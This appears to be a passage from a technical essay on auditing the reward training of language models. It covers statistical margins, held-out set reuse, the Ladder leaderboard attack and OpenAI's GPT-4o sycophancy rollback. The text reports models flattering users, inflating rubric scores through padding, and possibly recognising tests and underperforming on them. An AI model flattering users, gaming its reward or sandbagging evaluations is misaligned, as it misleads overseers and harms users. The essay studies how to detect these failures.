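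Frequent audits also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a developer audits 18 checkpoints and uses the 95% margin each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 60% if the errors are independent, and somewhat less if the checkpoints share prompts. Raising the limit from about two standard errors to three keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%. With 1,760 prompts, the limit is then 2.1 points, and the smallest change the audit would detect 80% of the time rises from 2.0 to 2.7 points. With four audits instead of 18, a limit of 1.8 points would be enough to keep the chance near 5%.

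These margins don't account for randomness in training. A large audit can show that one run's score is inflated, but a claim about a training method requires several runs.

The sample size for human preference comparisons needs a separate calculation. If 384 pairs have a clear winner, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about 5 percentage points. Detecting a true win rate of 55% rather than 50% with 80% probability takes about 785 pairs.

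### How repeated use wears out an audit

An audit stays independent of the policy only while nobody uses it to make decisions. If 18 checkpoints are equally good and a developer keeps the one with the highest audit score on 300 prompts, that score will probably be too high. It would be too high by about 0.03 if scores had a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts and the checkpoints' errors were independent. Checkpoints tested on the same prompts share some of the error, so the real excess would be smaller. If the developer also changes the rubric or the training method after each audit, those decisions gradually fit the audit's particular prompts and criteria.

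Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading a reused held-out set can become. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no method could predict labels with more than 50% accuracy. They then kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 that looked strongest. The resulting predictor was over 63% accurate on the held-out set but no better than chance on fresh data.

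Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the held-out set.

1. The procedure compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
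4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For m questions, a budget of B disagreements, a tolerance τ and a failure probability β, the number of held-out examples needed grows as

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so questions on which the training and held-out averages agree have little effect on the guarantee, while each disagreement uses up part of the budget. The guarantee also holds if some other guess replaces the training average. A developer could therefore predict that the audit score will rise by as much as the training score, and use the procedure to confirm or correct that prediction.

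However, the exact formula requires far more data than any rubric audit has. For 18 checkpoints, a budget of one, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, it requires about 4.5 million prompts. Dwork and colleagues say the formal values are not meant for direct use. They used looser settings in their own experiment, and the method still prevented overfitting.

SparseValidate, a simpler method in the same paper, suits a small audit better because it tells the developer only whether each checkpoint passed. With 1,760 prompts, the chance that an audit average is at least 5 points off is at most 0.03% for a checkpoint chosen in advance. If the developer stops after a second failure, the 17 results before the last of 18 checkpoints can include at most one failure, so only 18 sequences of results are possible. The chance of a 5-point error at the last checkpoint is then at most 18 ×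 0.03%, or about 0.5%. If the developer had seen each score to the nearest point, there would be about 10³⁴ possible sequences, and the same calculation would give no guarantee. Neither method protects against flaws in the audit's own criteria or judge.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning contests, where entrants can submit repeatedly and see each score. An entrant submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score better than chance, and submits their majority vote. The final list scores well on the leaderboard but no better than chance on other data. A developer who tried many small training changes, kept those that raised the audit score, and combined them could accidentally inflate the audit score in the same way.

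"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" describes a method that reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the practical version, the margin is one standard error of the paired differences between the two submissions. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.30 across 1,760 prompts, the margin is about 0.007, or 0.7 points on a 100-point scale.

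For k submissions and n test items, the largest errors grow as follows.

| | Growth of error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary leaderboard under attack | √(k/n) |
| Ladder, at worst | (log k / n)^(1/3) |
| Lower limit for any method | (log k / n)^(1/2) |

Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by only 1.4. However, halving the error in the Ladder's guarantee takes eight times as many items, and the guarantee weakens if one group can submit under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten teams that share an audit but keep separate records would need about ten times as many prompts.

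The Ladder can help a developer choose a checkpoint, but it can't reveal a decline because a worse score leaves the reported best unchanged. The audit therefore also needs pass-or-fail checks.

### Evidence from reused benchmarks

Reusing held-out data has sometimes done little harm in practice. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a contest to predict photo quality. The leading entries did slightly *worse* on the public leaderboard than on the hidden data that decided the final ranking, and the difference was within normal variation. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best behave much as the Ladder does.

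Image recognition researchers had for years used the CIFAR-10 benchmark to choose models when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images for it in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). Accuracy was 4% to 10% lower on the new images, but it dropped less for recent models than for older ones, even though recent models had had the most opportunity to fit the old test. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the check to ImageNet, a larger collection. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The paper attributes the lower scores on the new test to slightly harder images.

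The audit statistic showed no inflation of progress on these benchmarks, even though scores were lower on the new tests. This finding applies to researchers choosing among models by hand, with a fixed answer key. Training a policy directly on a score puts much more optimization pressure on that score, so a developer shouldn't expect a training rubric to stay as reliable. The finding does suggest that an audit can remain valid under moderate use if it never supplies the reward.

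An audit that has been used too often is easier to replace than a school test, because the developer can write new prompts, run every saved checkpoint on them, and recalculate D from the start of the run.

### Pupils and models as test takers

Pupils may not try hard on a low-stakes test, though Koretz and Béguin consider this less serious for trends than for comparisons at a single time. A language model may instead recognise a test and answer differently. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that developers can program models to underperform on benchmarks. To make an audit harder to recognise, a developer could mix its prompts with ordinary ones and write them in the same style.

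Missing results can distort both kinds of audit. In Kentucky, weaker pupils left the sample. In a model audit, the longest answers may reach a length limit or cause the judge to return an unreadable verdict. Dropping those answers would remove the ones that padding has damaged most. The developer should set a rule in advance, such as scoring a cut-off answer on its visible text and repeating failed gradings. Public benchmarks are also risky because their questions can end up in training data, much as old test papers reach teachers.

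### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer also has to decide what to do when the checks disagree. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks the company ran before release.

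| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the experts' impressions, but released it because of the positive results from users. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

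The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The user trial also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it wasn't a held-out check on that reward. A model trained to please users could be expected to pass it. The experts were judging something else, but their concerns weren't quantified, and there was no agreement that those concerns could stop the release.

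OpenAI later said the launch decision was wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when those concerns rest on testers' impressions and user trials look good. The failure shows why a developer should decide before a run how much a warning will count, though one company's account of one failure can't establish how often expert impressions are right.

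### A schedule for one run

A developer can run the first audit before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and regraded them with the weighted-sum reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Adding a needless high-risk test changed the score by +0.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about one point, so only the first of these effects is clearly larger than the noise. With these results, a developer could fix the reward before paying for a training run.

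The following schedule assumes a run of about 450 steps.

| When | What the developer does | Evidence for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Tests the reward with edited answers, compares judges with experts, grades the starting policy and writes down the limits for action | Tested in separate studies |
| Steps 25, 50 and 100, then every 50 steps | Grades 300 answers with the training judge and a reference judge | Tested, at intervals of 20 or 25 steps |
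| Steps 50, 150, 300 and 450 | Has a separate group grade 1,760 answers on held-out criteria and tell the training team only whether the policy passed | Held-out criteria tested; pass-or-fail reporting proposed |
| Steps 150 and 450 | Asks people to compare about 400 pairs of answers from the starting and current policies, without saying which is which | Tested on a smaller scale |
| Before release | Uses a sealed set of prompts once, and asks experts to try the model freely | Contests use sealed sets; their use here is proposed |

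The 300-answer checks can detect only changes of about 5 points or more. A developer who can't run them could track the self-internalisation gap between the larger audits, but that gap reveals only judge failure. The separate group should withhold the detailed scores until the run ends or the policy fails.

Each pattern calls for a different response.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
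| All scores rise by similar amounts | Real improvement | Continue |
| The training score rises faster, but the audit scores also rise | Real improvement plus inflation | Continue, and report the audit gain as the measure of progress |
| The reference judge's score falls on the rewarded criteria | Judge failure | Stop, return to an earlier checkpoint, and correct or replace the judge |
| The reference judge's score rises on the rewarded criteria but falls on the held-out ones | Missing criteria, or a scoring formula that lets easy criteria offset important ones | Stop, change the rubric or the formula, and restart from before the fall |
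| All rubric scores rise, but people prefer the old answers | Loss of an unlisted quality, or a change in the raters' standards | Pause, have the raters regrade old responses, and read the answers that lost |
| People prefer the new answers, but held-out criteria fall or experts object | A fault that people enjoy or can't see | Delay release until experts have examined the answers |
| All scores stay flat | Criteria that no longer distinguish the responses, or a policy that has stopped learning | Refresh the criteria or end the run |

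A training team that disagrees with a failed audit may be right, since held-out criteria can also be badly chosen. The team can test its objection by having experts compare answers from before and after the audit score fell, without telling them which are which. If the experts agree with the team, the separate group should write new audit criteria and use them to regrade every saved checkpoint, including the starting policy.
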